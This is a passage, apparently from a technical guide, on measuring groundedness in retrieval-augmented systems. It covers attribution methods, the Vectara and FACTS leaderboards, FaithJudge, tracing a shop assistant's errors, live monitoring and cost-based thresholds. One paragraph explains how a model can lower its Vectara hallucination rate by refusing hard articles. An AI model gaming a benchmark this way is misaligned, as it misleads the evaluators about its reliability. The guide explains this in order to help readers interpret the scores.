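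If the model had learned the refund rule in training, the four probabilities might be 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89. Passage 2's weight would then be only about 0.2, even though it supports the phrase just as well as before.

With two sources, the software can try all four combinations. It can't try every combination of 98 sentences, but 32 random combinations were enough for a context of that length in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, and the number of combinations needed grows slowly with the length of the context. Attributing an answer still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it.

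The researchers tested the scores by deleting the top-ranked sentences and measuring how much the statement's probability fell. On two small models, ContextCite with 32 combinations matched or beat the alternatives, including methods based on attention weights and on similarity of meaning. It can also find a passage that the model misread. If the assistant misread passage 1 and wrote that return shipping is free, ContextCite should point to that passage, while a search for supporting sources would find nothing.

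The method can fail when several sources contain the same fact, because removing one of them changes little. It can also miss indirect support. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no source, because the model can infer it from the first. Users can check the linear fit by holding out a few combinations and testing whether the weights predict their results.

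### Reading probabilities and activations

A cheaper method compares the probability of a sentence with all the passages and with none. Bouke calculates the average difference over the sentence's T tokens:

gap = (1/T) × Σ [ log p(token | passages) − log p(token | no passages) ]

If the average log-probability is −0.3 with the passages and −1.5 without them, the gap is 1.2. A gap near zero means the passages made little difference, so the software flags the sentence as possibly unsupported.

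On RAGTruth, the gap had an AUC of 0.745, about the same as ContextCite's 0.736 but well below MiniCheck's 0.83. Its AUC fell to 0.60 on short factual answers. A model can often produce such answers from memory, so even a well-supported sentence may have a small gap. The version that needed the least computation used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and had an AUC of 0.717, with about 60% of MiniCheck's computation. A team that only wants to know whether the passages support a sentence has little reason to use the gap if it can run MiniCheck.

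Other detectors read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *ReDeEP* (2024) calculates one score for the model's use of the retrieved context and another for its use of stored knowledge, then combines them to predict hallucinations. It outperformed methods that relied on only one of the two sources.

LatentAudit, by Yu and colleagues, averages activations over the most informative words of the answer and measures how far the result is from a numerical representation of the passages. On biomedical questions answered by Llama-3-8B, it had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.948 for a GPT-4o judge. It took less than a millisecond per answer, while the judge took about five seconds. The unfaithful examples in this test came from swapping in contradictory passages, which are easier to detect than partial support.

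The studies described here don't compare these activation-based detectors with MiniCheck, so it isn't clear whether they are more accurate than trained checkers. Their published scores measure how well they predict whether an answer has support, so a high AUC doesn't prove that a detector can tell whether a model used a passage or answered from memory.

Users of closed models usually can't run these methods on the model that wrote the answer. LatentAudit and ReDeEP need its activations, which a commercial service doesn't normally provide. ContextCite and the gap need the probability of a fixed text when the passages are altered, but many services return only new text, or give probabilities only for the words they generate. Bouke instead calculates the gap with a separate open model. That can help find unsupported sentences, but it measures how much the open model depends on the passages,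 and the closed model may have behaved differently.

The shop can use removal and replacement with any model, since they only require editing the prompt and reading the answer. If it changes one fact in each of 100 questions and 97 answers give the new value, the assistant probably follows such changes between 92% and 99% of the time. The shop should look at the other three answers first, since they may show which policies the assistant will keep getting wrong after an update.

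## Reading public benchmarks and leaderboards

A team choosing a model for its RAG system will probably look at a public ranking before it tests anything. The two best known are Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard and Google's FACTS Grounding. Both give a model a document and use other models to judge whether the document supports the response. The published figures may not match the error rates a team would see in its own product, because they depend heavily on the documents, the judges and the scoring rules. Both companies changed some of these in late 2025.

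### How Vectara's ranking works

Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a concise summary. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, limits the summary to 20% of the article's length, and supplies a fixed sentence for the model to use if it can't summarize the text. HHEM, Vectara's classifier, then scores each summary against its article, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

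hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 / summaries written

answer rate = summaries written / articles supplied

Because refusals don't count toward the hallucination rate, a model can lower its rate by refusing to summarize hard articles. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of its summaries of 7,000 easy articles and 30% of its summaries of 700 hard ones. Its overall hallucination rate is 7.3%. If it refuses all the hard articles, its hallucination rate falls to 5%, but its answer rate falls to 91%. Vectara left models with answer rates below 95% out of its main chart, which limits how much a model can gain this way.

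Longer summaries are more likely to fail, as with any score for whole answers. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can check whether a low hallucination rate comes with very short summaries.

### Vectara's new dataset

The original leaderboard, from 2023, used about 1,000 short texts from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. According to Tamber and colleagues, their median length was 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. Models eventually did so well that the ranking could hardly separate the leaders. In August 2025, the leading models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.3%, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which holds a copy of Vectara's results page. On 1,000 texts, that is 6 flagged summaries versus 13, so chance could account for much of the order.

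In November 2025, Vectara revised the prompt and replaced the dataset with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are complex. One of the easier texts is a personal account of panic attacks, and a harder one, from an electronic device's reference manual, explains how signals on the device's input pins determine how it starts up.

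The lowest rate on the new leaderboard at its launch was 3.3%, more than five times the lowest rate in August. Several leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates above 10%. Vectara found that hallucination rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. A harder test would therefore produce higher rates from the same models, so the increase isn't evidence that models got worse in three months. Vectara changed the articles and the prompt together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

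### How FACTS Grounding works

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang et al., 2024) introduced Google's benchmark, which has 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024). Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. People wrote the requests, which include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks. In one, the user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for current window washers.

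Several judge models read each response. A judge fails a response of any length if even one claim that needs grounding is not supported by the prompt. The judges also check whether the response addresses the request. Otherwise a model could pass by writing that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked for the main reasons its revenue fell.

With N responses and J judges, the score is

score = (1/J) Σⱼ [ (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢⱼ × eᵢ ]

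Here gᵢⱼ is 1 if judge j rates response i fully grounded, and eᵢ is 1 if the response addresses the request. Both are otherwise 0. An evasive answer therefore lowers a model's FACTS score, whereas a refusal does not affect its Vectara hallucination rate.

### New judges for the same prompts

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) describes version 2 of FACTS Grounding, which Google released in December 2025. Version 2 keeps the same documents and requests but replaces the original judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and uses slightly different instructions.

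The top score on FACTS Grounding fell from 83.6% in the first ranking, in December 2024, to 74.2% in the second a year later, even though the later leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is newer and stronger than the earlier one, Gemini 2.0 Flash. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a self-reported figure from Google, apparently on version 1. That is 13.6 points above the model's score in the second ranking, but the comparison is rough because the preview may differ from the model tested later.

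A better comparison uses 320 human-labeled responses that both the old and new judges scored. The published precision and recall figures imply the following counts.

| Judge | Responses passed | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 307 (96%) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 271 (85%) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 247 (77%) | 19 | 54 |
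| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 245 (77%) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 205 (64%) | 46 | 69 |

On average, the old judges passed 86% of the responses and the new ones passed 70%. Changing the judges therefore lowered the score by almost 16 points on the same responses. People passed 79%, so the old judges were too lenient on this set and the new ones too strict. The new judges catch far more ungrounded responses, but they also reject more good ones.

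Because of these errors, a FACTS score is hard to interpret as the share of responses that are grounded. If the new judges always made errors at these rates, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, and a model with an unsupported claim in every response would score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, which is below even the lower figure. Either the judges' error rates vary between models, or o3 lost many points for not addressing the request.

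Scores from different versions of either benchmark shouldn't appear on the same chart. To measure progress over time, someone has to run the old and new models on the same documents with the same prompt and judges.

### FaithJudge

FaithJudge, by Tamber and colleagues, gives a language model judge examples of errors that people found in other responses to the same source. To assess one of FaithBench's ten summaries of an article, the judge receives the other nine, along with the faulty words, the related parts of the article, and a label for how serious each error is. These examples can show which details in the article models tend to get wrong.

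FaithJudge raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 69% to 84%, as mentioned earlier. It also raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faulty and clean summaries, to 82.1%, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier method. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors and passed 176 of 203 clean ones. With more examples, it caught more errors but raised slightly more false alarms.

The gain was smaller on easier material. On RAGTruth's question-answering responses, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% with the FACTS Grounding instructions to 85.4% with FaithJudge.

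Better judging also brought the ranking closer to the human labels. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, Vectara's original leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed only 6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original leaderboard because it covered many more articles and relied on HHEM, one of the detectors used to pick FaithBench's hard cases.

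Tamber and colleagues had three models act as FaithJudge on the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini itself flagged 31 (6%), o3-mini flagged 52 (10%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 (14%). Like the TREC judges, they agreed more closely on rankings than on rates. When ranking the three models, all put Llama last and disagreed only about whether Gemini or o3-mini came first.

FaithJudge doesn't reward useful writing, so a model that copied the source word for word would avoid hallucinations and score very well.

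### Standings in late 2025

The table combines Vectara's results from November 2025 with Google's from December 9, 2025. The FaithJudge rates come from *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). A dash means the figure is missing from the announcement or poster.

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 (higher is better) | Vectara hallucination rate (lower is better) | FaithJudge hallucination rate (lower is better) |
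|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | – | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | – | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | Over 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | Over 10% | – |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | Over 10% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | – | 11.9% |
| o3 | 36.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | – | 3.3% | – |

Vectara also reported that Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 were close behind Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Companies have released many models since these launches, so anyone choosing a model now should use the live tables in Vectara's repository and on Kaggle, the data science site that hosts FACTS.

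Most of the FACTS scores have a margin of error of about 2 points, so the table doesn't show which of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is best. Vectara's 3.3% hallucination rate has a margin of only about 0.4 points because it is based on 7,700 articles. That margin accounts for the choice of articles but not for HHEM's mistakes, which a larger dataset doesn't reduce.

Readers can also pick the wrong number from the FACTS page. Google's main ranking uses the "FACTS Score", which averages Grounding with three other tests that cover image questions, answering from memory, and answering with web search. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%, but fourth on Grounding. The other tests measure factual correctness, which can differ sharply from groundedness. For example, o3 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the memory test, 57.1% to 30.6%, but scored far below it on Grounding.

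Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concludes from the top score that even the best models get facts wrong about one time in three. That overstates the error rate in everyday use because Google's researchers chose hard questions. For the memory test, they kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer.

### Why the rankings disagree

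GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the top four on FACTS Grounding, yet both had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard. The benchmarks set different tasks. Vectara tests only summarization and forbids inference, so a model that draws a sensible conclusion from the article may lose points. FACTS Grounding includes question answering and rewriting, and its judges accept statements that need no grounding. It also penalizes vague answers, which favors models that write more detailed responses.

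FaithJudge's results show that hallucination rates can vary widely by task even with the same judge, so an overall ranking isn't enough for a team to choose a model for its product. GPT-4o hallucinated in 7 of 139 answers to questions (5%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 13 (9%). The order reversed when the models wrote descriptions of businesses from structured data, with 30 faulty responses out of 150 for GPT-4o (20%) and 19 for Claude (13%). The small Llama 3.1 model did reasonably well on questions, with 17 errors in 139 answers, but more than half of its business descriptions contained an error.

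The judges could also favor models from their own companies. Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies, Google and OpenAI, to reduce this bias. The top four models on FACTS Grounding all come from these companies, but so do GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which scored below 50%. This bias alone therefore doesn't explain the ranking, though a smaller bias could still affect the order of models with close scores.

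### Reasoning models and summaries

Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics and programming. Vectara noted that many of them did poorly on its new leaderboard, with hallucination rates above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Vectara had seen a similar pattern earlier, and its *How we fine-tuned Mockingbird V3 MM for semiconductor AI agents* links to an analysis of why DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3, a model from the same company that doesn't generate these steps.

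Other results don't support a general rule about reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, led FACTS Grounding, but two other reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, ranked below the non-reasoning GPT-4.1. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate of 9.8%, lower than GPT-4.1's 11.9%.

Most of these comparisons are between models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. A fairer test would run one model on the same documents with reasoning on and off, and report the length of its responses. A team can run this test itself on any model that allows reasoning to be turned on and off. Until it does, Vectara's results are a good reason not to assume that a more expensive reasoning model will summarize documents more faithfully.

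### Companies that rank products they sell

Vectara sells RAG software, a hallucination detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it ended the announcement of its new leaderboard by recommending the detector and the correction tool. High error rates help sell such products. The company has also ranked its own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which was fifth in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%, according to the copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms. Google develops Gemini and uses a Gemini model as one of the two judges for FACTS Grounding.

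Neither company's results consistently favor its own interests. Google's own test ranked Gemini 3 Pro, its newest model at the time, behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vectara's leaderboard ranked a Google model first, which has no obvious benefit for Vectara. These results are reassuring, but they don't replace an outside check, because the choice of documents and judges can unintentionally affect scores.

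Outsiders could check much of Vectara's original leaderboard. Vectara posted dataset files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and anyone could download the open version of HHEM. But accounts differ on which version produced the published scores. Tamber and colleagues write that the original leaderboard used the open version, while Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* describes the leaderboard as running on the commercial one.

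The new leaderboard is less open. Vectara keeps the articles private and scores the summaries with commercial HHEM, so outsiders can't check whether a flagged summary contains an error. Keeping the articles private does prevent developers from training their models on them. Vectara could keep that protection and still publish a few hundred articles it no longer uses, with their summaries and verdicts, or let an independent group check a sample.

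FACTS Grounding makes about half of its prompts public, while Kaggle keeps the rest private and runs the tests. Cheng and colleagues name the judges and report their error rates. Outsiders can repeat the public half of the test and look for large discrepancies. Kaggle isn't independent, however, because Google owns it and Kaggle staff helped write the FACTS papers.

### Choosing a model for a private system

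Neither leaderboard tests a complete RAG system, because both give the model a document and leave out the retriever. The headphone shop's assistant may receive the wrong help page, two pages that conflict, or no useful page, and a model that summarizes long reports well may still guess in those cases. The shop's passages are also far shorter than a 32,000-token document, so the assistant's error rate could be much lower than the published one.

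A leaderboard is most useful for making a shortlist. The shop should give more weight to question-answering results than to summarization results, and ignore differences of a point or two. It could then run three or four models on its own test set, with its own retriever and instructions, and check the judge on answers from each model. If the model it already uses is on the shortlist, the shop can see whether the leaderboard ranks the models in the same order as its own test. If the rankings differ, it should follow its own results, as long as the gap between models is larger than the margin of error in those results.

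The shop also needs to record the exact version and settings of the model it tests. GPT-5 scored 69.6% on FACTS Grounding and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, so a newer release with a similar name may not be a safe replacement.

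## Finding the cause of a failure and monitoring a live system

The headphone shop's assistant will sometimes give a bad answer, however carefully the shop chooses its model. A low groundedness score doesn't show what to repair, which is one source of the results-actionability gap described earlier. The shop can usually find the faulty part by tracing the needed passage from the document collection to the answer.

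### Tracing a bad answer

Someone should first confirm that the answer is bad, since judges make mistakes. The shop can then work through five questions and stop at the first "no".

| Question | How to check | Measure | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the collection contain the needed passage? | Search the documents by hand | Share of test questions the documents can answer | Add or update a page |
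| Did the retriever return it? | Read the retriever's log | Context recall and context precision | Change the search method or the page's wording |
| Did it reach the prompt? | Read the saved prompt | Context recall, recalculated on the prompt text | Raise the length limit or fix the reordering step |
| Did the model use it? | Compare the passage with the answer | Answer relevance | Remove distracting passages or change the instructions |
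| Did the answer stay within the passages? | Check each claim | Groundedness | Tighten the instructions or change the model |

The order matters because an early fault often causes later ones. A model that never received the right passage may invent an answer, and stricter instructions would then only turn a wrong answer into a refusal. The shop should rerun the question after each repair, since one answer can have two faults.

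*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes a similar procedure for Dropbox Dash, a workplace search assistant. If the system never retrieved a document, engineers check the retrieval logs. If the model did not use a retrieved document, they look for a badly structured or shortened prompt. If the score looks wrong, they rerun the judge on examples that people have labeled.

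Groundedness is still the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved context supports. Context recall and context precision are simple ratios too:

context recall = reference-answer claims that the retrieved passages support / all reference-answer claims

context precision = retrieved passages that help to answer the question / all retrieved passages

Some tools also score context precision higher when the useful passages are near the top of the list. Context recall needs a reference answer, so the shop can calculate it on its test set but not on live questions.

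Es and colleagues measure answer relevance by having a model read the answer and write n questions that it would fit:

answer relevance = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

Here q is the user's question, qᵢ is one of the generated questions, and sim is the similarity of their vectors. An answer about gift cards would produce questions about gift cards, which would have low similarity to a question about refunds.

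### Two failures with different causes

A customer asks whether they can return headphones bought on sale. The assistant replies that the shop accepts returns of any item within 30 days, but one help page reads "Clearance items: exchange only." Another customer asks who pays for return shipping, and the assistant replies that it is free. In both cases, the retriever returned five passages and all five reached the prompt.

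| | Sale headphones | Return shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Context recall | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Context precision | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| Groundedness | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| Answer relevance | High | High |
| Cause | The retriever missed the clearance page | The model contradicted passage 1 |

The answer about sale headphones is fully grounded because passage 1 says that customers may return "any item", so a groundedness check would not detect this failure. The retriever probably missed the right page because the page says "clearance" and the customer said "sale". The shop could add "sale" to the page.

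To find the cause of the shipping error, the shop can rerun the question 20 times with passage 1 alone. If the error disappears, the other four passages were probably distracting the model. If it remains, the instructions or the model need changing.

The outdated 30-day deadline has a third cause, the collection itself, so changing the retriever or the model wouldn't fix it.

### Better retrieval without better answers

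Improving a retriever does not always improve the answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that retrieving more passages put the right evidence in the prompt more often, but that answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell.

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers questions about 947 AI policy documents. They trained its retriever on policy questions and separately trained its language model, Mistral-7B, on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They then tested the combinations on 300 questions.

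| Retriever | Language model | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.581 |
| Original | Original | 0.605 |
| Trained | Original | 0.580 |
| Original | Trained | 0.601 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.559 |

On a separate set of 50 questions, training moved the first relevant passage closer to the top of the retriever's list. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of that passage, rose from 0.64 to as much as 0.75. Yet the answers were no more accurate. The 2.5-point drop from using the trained retriever with the original model could easily be chance on 300 questions, so the results don't show that better retrieval does harm.

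Worse retrieval may explain this result. The system gives the model the top 20 passages, and training reduced the share of relevant passages in that set from 59% to between 48% and 51%, depending on the training method. (The comparison favors the original retriever, because annotators labeled only passages that it had found.) A team should therefore measure recall at the number of passages its model receives.

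Mathur and colleagues also warn that a stronger retriever can lead the model to make up answers more confidently when the collection lacks the right document. For a question about the 2026 US defense authorization act, which wasn't in the collection, the retriever found earlier years' acts, and the model sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law. For a question about South Korea, the retriever returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the model answered as if they described South Korea. These are individual examples, and they don't count how often such errors occurred with each retriever.

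### Prompt changes with mixed effects

Changing the prompt can also improve one measure and worsen another. In Commey's experiment, the generic prompt lowered Llama 3's pass rate on RAG questions but raised its pass rate on following instructions from 8 of 15 cases to 10. Its pass rate on extracting data from text fell from 20 of 20 cases to 18.

The new prompt had two parts, a general system message and a list of rules, and Commey tested each part alone. Neither part alone affected the pass rate on the RAG questions, which fell only when the prompt contained both. A team that tested each edit separately would therefore have missed the problem. The counts are small, but the result is a good reason to rerun the whole test set on the final prompt.

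Dropbox automatically runs about 150 chosen questions whenever an engineer proposes a change, and returns scores in under ten minutes. Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many of their failures came from prompt edits, and report that changing one word could badly damage citation accuracy.

### Systems that search several times

Research agents search, read the results, and use what they learn to write the next query. A guess at one step can therefore determine which documents they find later.

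Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how long the warranty on their headphones lasts. The assistant assumes the headphones are the X200 model, although nothing in the conversation or the documents indicates this. It searches for "X200 warranty", finds a page that lists a two-year warranty, and replies, "The X200 has a two-year warranty." The page supports this answer, so a judge that compares the answer only with that page will pass it and miss the unsupported assumption about the model.

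In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) looked for such errors in the search agent Search-R1's runs on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Among the runs that ended in a correct answer, 20% contained a flawed step on HotpotQA, the easiest benchmark, and 44% and 55% did on the other two. Between 11% and 31% of the correct runs contained fabricated claims with no evidence behind them.

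More capable agents have the same problem. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Annotators divided each run into segments and marked those in which a mistaken, unsupported or premature judgment affected the path to the answer. They found at least one such segment in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the successful ones. Errors were much more common per segment when the agent made a decision or wrote its conclusion than when it searched.

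*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often errors spread. Six research agents were given 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims were unsupported by anything they had retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong source. But among the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. The warranty type of error therefore seems to be rare at any single step, though it has many chances to occur in a long run.

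### Checking each step

A step-level check compares each intermediate claim with the documents the agent had already retrieved when it made the claim. If the agent guesses a fact and later finds a page that happens to confirm it, an audit that uses all the documents at once will miss the guess.

GraphRail, the tool that Jeon and colleagues built, works this way. A small language model converts the question, the documents and the agent's reasoning into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Software then matches the statements and gives each part of the question one of six labels:

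- **Grounded:** the documents support the agent's claim.
- **Conflict:** the documents give a different value.
- **Unsupported:** the agent states a value that the documents don't contain.
- **Unused:** the evidence is there, but the agent hasn't addressed it.
- **Open:** the agent is working on this part and hasn't settled it.
- **Missing:** there is neither evidence nor reasoning.

These labels indicate different repairs, as the five questions do for a single search. The agent should search again when the label is "missing" and reconsider its claim when the label is "unsupported."

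GraphRail found 96% of the faulty Search-R1 runs on HotpotQA, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. However, only 58% of the runs GraphRail flagged were faulty, compared with 83% for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers rank the tools by F6, which treats recall as six times as important as precision, and GraphRail ranks first with 94. Its high recall is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' failure analysis found errors in about 55% of Search-R1's runs on this benchmark, so a tool that flagged every run would score about 98.

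The tool can also send its labels to the agent during a run. This raised Search-R1's accuracy on one benchmark from 38.8% to 46.4% but slightly lowered the accuracy of another agent, ReAct, on two of the three benchmarks.

Identifying the step where a run went wrong is harder than detecting that it failed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best method identified the first faulty segment in 24% of runs, and in 12% of the hard ones. *AgentHallu* (2026) reports that, on a different set of 693 agent runs, the best model found the responsible step 41.1% of the time, and 11.6% when the error involved using a tool.

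Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, replaced or corrupted the results of one of an agent's searches and then let it continue, so they knew for certain which search was at fault. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, still answered correctly more than 80% of the time. For the runs that failed, they tested two methods of finding the faulty search. One used a language model as a judge, and the other repaired one search at a time to see whether the answer became correct. When the fault was at the second or third search, the methods identified it in 25% to 48% of failed runs. Both methods used the correct answer to the question, which a live system doesn't have, and the estimates come from only 36 and 21 failed runs.

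For now, a team should treat an automatic diagnosis as a suggestion and have a person read the log. The log has to contain every query, the documents it returned, and the claims the agent took from them. It makes sense to start with the early steps, because for the Gemini and OpenAI agents in Zhan and colleagues' study, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run.

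### Checking live answers

A test set covers only the questions somebody thought to include, so the shop should also check answers to real customers. It can score a sample of answers after sending them, or score every answer before sending it and hold back the bad ones.

Dropbox scores a sample of live answers in parallel with users' requests, which adds no delay, and tracks the median scores over one, six and 24 hours. A sudden drop alerts the team, which can return to an earlier version. Engineers also turn low-scoring answers into new test cases.

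A system with little traffic needs to be measured over longer periods. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers a week and samples 500, of which the judge normally flags 6%. The margin of error on the weekly rate is about 2 percentage points, so a rise to 10% would stand out but a rise to 7% would not. An hourly rate would be almost useless because it would be based on about three answers. If each check costs one cent, checking the sample costs $5 a week, and checking every answer would cost $100.

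Blocking requires checking every answer before the customer sees it, so speed matters. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes less than half a second. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, a small Granite judge took about 0.2 seconds per run, while GPT-4.1-mini took 2 to 3 seconds and the versions of GraphRail took 1 to 5 seconds.

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a service that can block a low-scoring answer or only report it. AWS warns that if an application displays text while the model is still generating it, the customer may read an irrelevant answer before the service flags it. A shop that wants to block answers therefore has to hold the text until the check finishes. It could instead show a doubtful answer with a warning and a link to the help page, which does less harm than blocking when the check flags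 a good answer by mistake.

A single score for a whole answer can hide an error if the answer is long. Google's support score is roughly the share of an answer's claims that the sources support, with each sentence counted as one claim. In one of Google's examples, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* but wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast, and scores 0.54. A ten-sentence answer with one false sentence would score about 0.9. A cutoff of 0.7 would block the short answer and pass the long one, although each contains one false sentence. Google also offers a score for each claim, which avoids this problem.

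### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold catches more bad answers but blocks more good ones. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 weekly answers contain an unsupported claim, and the shop tests two thresholds on labeled data. A blocked answer costs $4, because an employee has to reply instead. A bad answer that reaches a customer costs $20 on average in complaints and refunds.

| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 |
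|---|---|---|
| Bad answers blocked | 300 | 450 |
| Bad answers missed | 200 | 50 |
| Good answers blocked (false alarms) | 190 | 1,425 |
| Cost of employees' replies | $1,960 | $7,500 |
| Cost of missed errors | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $5,960 | $8,500 |

With no check, the 500 bad answers would cost $10,000. Both settings save money, but the lower one saves more, even though it misses four times as many errors.

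The reason is in the extra answers that the stricter setting blocks. There are 1,385 of them, and only 150, or 10.8%, are bad. If p is the chance that an answer is bad, letting it through costs p × $20 on average, and blocking it costs $4. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only when

p > cost of a blocked answer / cost of a missed error = 4/20 = 20%

If a missed error cost $100, the limit would be 4%, and the stricter setting would be cheaper, at $12,500 compared with $21,960. A pharmacy and a headphone shop could therefore rightly choose different thresholds for the same checker.

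The shop has to find p from its own labeled answers, because a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an answer has an 80% chance of being good. It also has to repeat the measurement when the checker changes. AWS offers one version that lowers the score for reasonable inferences and another that accepts them, and the same answer can score differently on each. For conversational answers on the more lenient version, AWS suggests 0.7, but only as a starting point.

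### Setting a pass mark

No single minimum score for release can be right for every system. The refund answer alone scored anywhere from 0 to 0.86 under different rules, and scores also depend on the judge and the questions. An average of 0.9 also does not distinguish a system that makes unsupported claims about the color of a box from one that makes them about the dose of a drug.

Published targets vary for the same reason. Dropbox requires a score of at least 0.85 for source selection because that suits its product. Commey proposes that the top five results include at least 80% of the relevant passages, but calls such figures rules of thumb and suggests 95% or more for medical advice.

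The shop can derive a mark from the losses it is willing to accept:

highest acceptable error rate = acceptable loss / (number of answers × cost of one error)

If the shop will accept $2,000 a week, the limit is 2,000 / (10,000 × 20), or 1% of answers. If a live check stops 60% of the bad answers, up to 2.5% of the assistant's answers can be bad before the check, because 40% of 2.5% is 1%. Errors that could cause serious harm need their own, much lower limit, so that good performance on harmless questions can't make up for them.

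The test must also be large enough to show that the system meets the limit. If people check n randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. The shop would need about 120 answers with no errors to support a limit of 2.5%, and about 300 for 1%. If it finds a few errors, it needs a larger sample, and the upper end of the margin of error should be below the limit.

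## How law, liability and public purchasing shape what gets tested

Laws, courts and customers give developers reasons to run some tests. Accuracy duties, false-advertising cases and lawsuits over wrong answers encourage them to check facts and sources. Online safety laws and bans on sexual imagery encourage them to check for harmful content. Few of these rules mention groundedness, and some bind only one company or have not yet taken effect.

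| Pressure | What it encourages developers to measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's accuracy duty | Accuracy, by a metric the provider chooses | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Accuracy principle in EU and UK data protection law | Whether statements about people are true | Binding, though regulators' guidance on AI is not |
| Generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency | Invented content and false citations | Voluntary |
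| US federal purchasing memo | Truthfulness, handling of uncertainty, political bias | Binds agencies until December 2027 and reaches vendors through contracts |
| Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies | Hallucination rates with a stated definition | Binds one company, until 2029 unless it ends early |
| Rulings on wrong chatbot answers and invented court cases | Whether answers match the policy and cited cases exist | Bind the parties |
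| EU ban on AI-made intimate and child abuse imagery | Whether safeguards prevent it | Binding since December 2, 2026 |
| Online safety laws | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Binding on the services they cover |
| Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic risks | California's is in force; the others start in January 2027 |

### Accuracy in European law

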